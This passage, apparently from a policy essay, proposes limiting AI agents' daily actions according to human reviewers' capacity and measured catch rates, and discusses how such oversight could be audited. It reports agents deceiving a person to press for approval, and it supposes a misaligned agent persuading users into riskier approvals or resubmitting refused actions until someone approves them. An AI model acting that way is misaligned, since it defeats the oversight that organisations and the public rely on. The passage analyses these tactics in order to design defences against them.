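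The rule works poorly when the AI is better at the task than any reviewer. Htin gives the example of software that detects tumours from patterns people can't see. Doctors can't verify its findings by eye, so a strict capacity rule would set the limit at zero even if patients did better with the software. In such cases, the regulator should require other evidence instead of a human catch rate, such as biopsy results or an independent automated check, and accept that the permission no longer depends mainly on the reviewers.

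### Nobody knows the true error rate

The example assumed that 1% of proposed actions are harmful, but a real company wouldn't know the actual share. If it were 5%, the 378 permitted actions would include about 19 harmful ones, and reviewers with an 80% catch rate would miss nearly four a day instead of fewer than one, while still meeting the required catch rate. A limit based on catch rate alone can therefore allow more harm than intended.

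A company can estimate the agent's error rate from its reviewers' results. If reviewers stop three harmful actions a day and catch 80% of planted errors, the agent probably attempted about 3.75 harmful actions a day. But if they catch only 40% of the agent's real errors, because these are subtler than the planted ones, the true number is 7.5. Experts should therefore also re-examine a random sample of approved actions, though a small sample won't establish the true rate.

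People also disagree about what counts as harmful. Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions while playing reviewers with different attitudes. The "pragmatic" reviewer objected to 38 actions and the "cautious" one to 80. If an examiner treated the cautious reviewer's answers as correct, the pragmatic reviewer's catch rate could be at most 48%, even if it made no mistakes by its own standard. Human experts might agree more than these simulated reviewers did.

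A company can limit its tests to cases on which independent experts agree, as the yearly test for Pap screeners does, but it then needs a written policy for debatable cases. Uncertainty about the error rate is also a reason to start with a low limit and raise it as evidence accumulates. If the true rate is 5%, a company that starts with 100 actions a day has to deal with five harmful proposals a day while it learns the rate, compared with 100 a day if it starts with all 2,000 actions.

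### Agents that argue for approval

Planted errors usually come with no argument for approving them, but an agent can argue for its own requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that used deception during the institute's tests to press a person for approval, though the person refused. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors when they are described neutrally might catch far fewer when each comes with a confident explanation. At least some planted errors should therefore include the most persuasive justification an agent can write.

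Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, argues that approvers need independent context as well as the agent's own account. For a payment, the screen could show the original invoice, the supplier's bank details from the company's records and the exact amount that would leave the account. The reviewer would make a first judgement from these before reading the agent's explanation, which may still be useful.

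Reviewers may have the evidence they need but use it poorly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific problems. Targeted checks take longer, so a persuasive agent should have a lower daily limit than the formula gives for an agent that only states the facts.

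Agents also shouldn't be able to resubmit a refused action until a reviewer approves it. If reviewers catch a harmful action 80% of the time, and the agent can resubmit it to a different reviewer with a new argument, the chance that someone approves it within five attempts is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The system should treat a resubmission as the same request, show the earlier refusal, and send it to the same reviewer or someone more senior.

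Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. A rule that relaxed approval requirements because reviewers rarely objected would make this easier. A capacity limit doesn't stop such an agent from deceiving people, but it restricts its chances to do so. If even alert reviewers can't reliably see through an agent's arguments, the company shouldn't let it take irreversible actions with their approval as the only safeguard.

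### Who would hold the permission, and who would check it

The permission should belong to the organisation that runs the agents and employs the reviewers, because it controls both the workload and the staffing. The developer can't know how many reviewers each customer has on duty. The developer could hold a separate autonomy certificate that sets the most an agent may do for any customer. Each customer's reviewer capacity would then determine how much the agent may do for that customer within that limit.

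Individual reviewers shouldn't hold the permission, because they could be blamed for a caseload their employer set. Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure, and gives the example of the safety driver in the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family.

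The company's software could calculate the limit each morning from the rota and the latest test results, and release no more actions than the limit allows. A regulator would not need to approve the daily number, but an outside body would check whether the people on the rota were at work, whether the tests resembled the agents' real mistakes, and whether any actions had bypassed the queue.

Feng and colleagues suggest that government agencies, non-profits or private companies could act as the outside body for the certificates. The same bodies could verify reviewer capacity, although a private auditor that depends on the company for its fees may hesitate to halve the company's output. It would be safer for a sector's regulator to choose the auditor and charge the company. Banking and medical regulators already know what a serious mistake looks like in their fields, so they are better placed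 than a general AI agency to set the required catch rates.

A company could enforce the limit without waiting for a regulator by giving its risk department the authority to lower it and preventing the managers who depend on the agents' output from raising it. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but customers and the public would still have to trust the company's own report of its catch rate.
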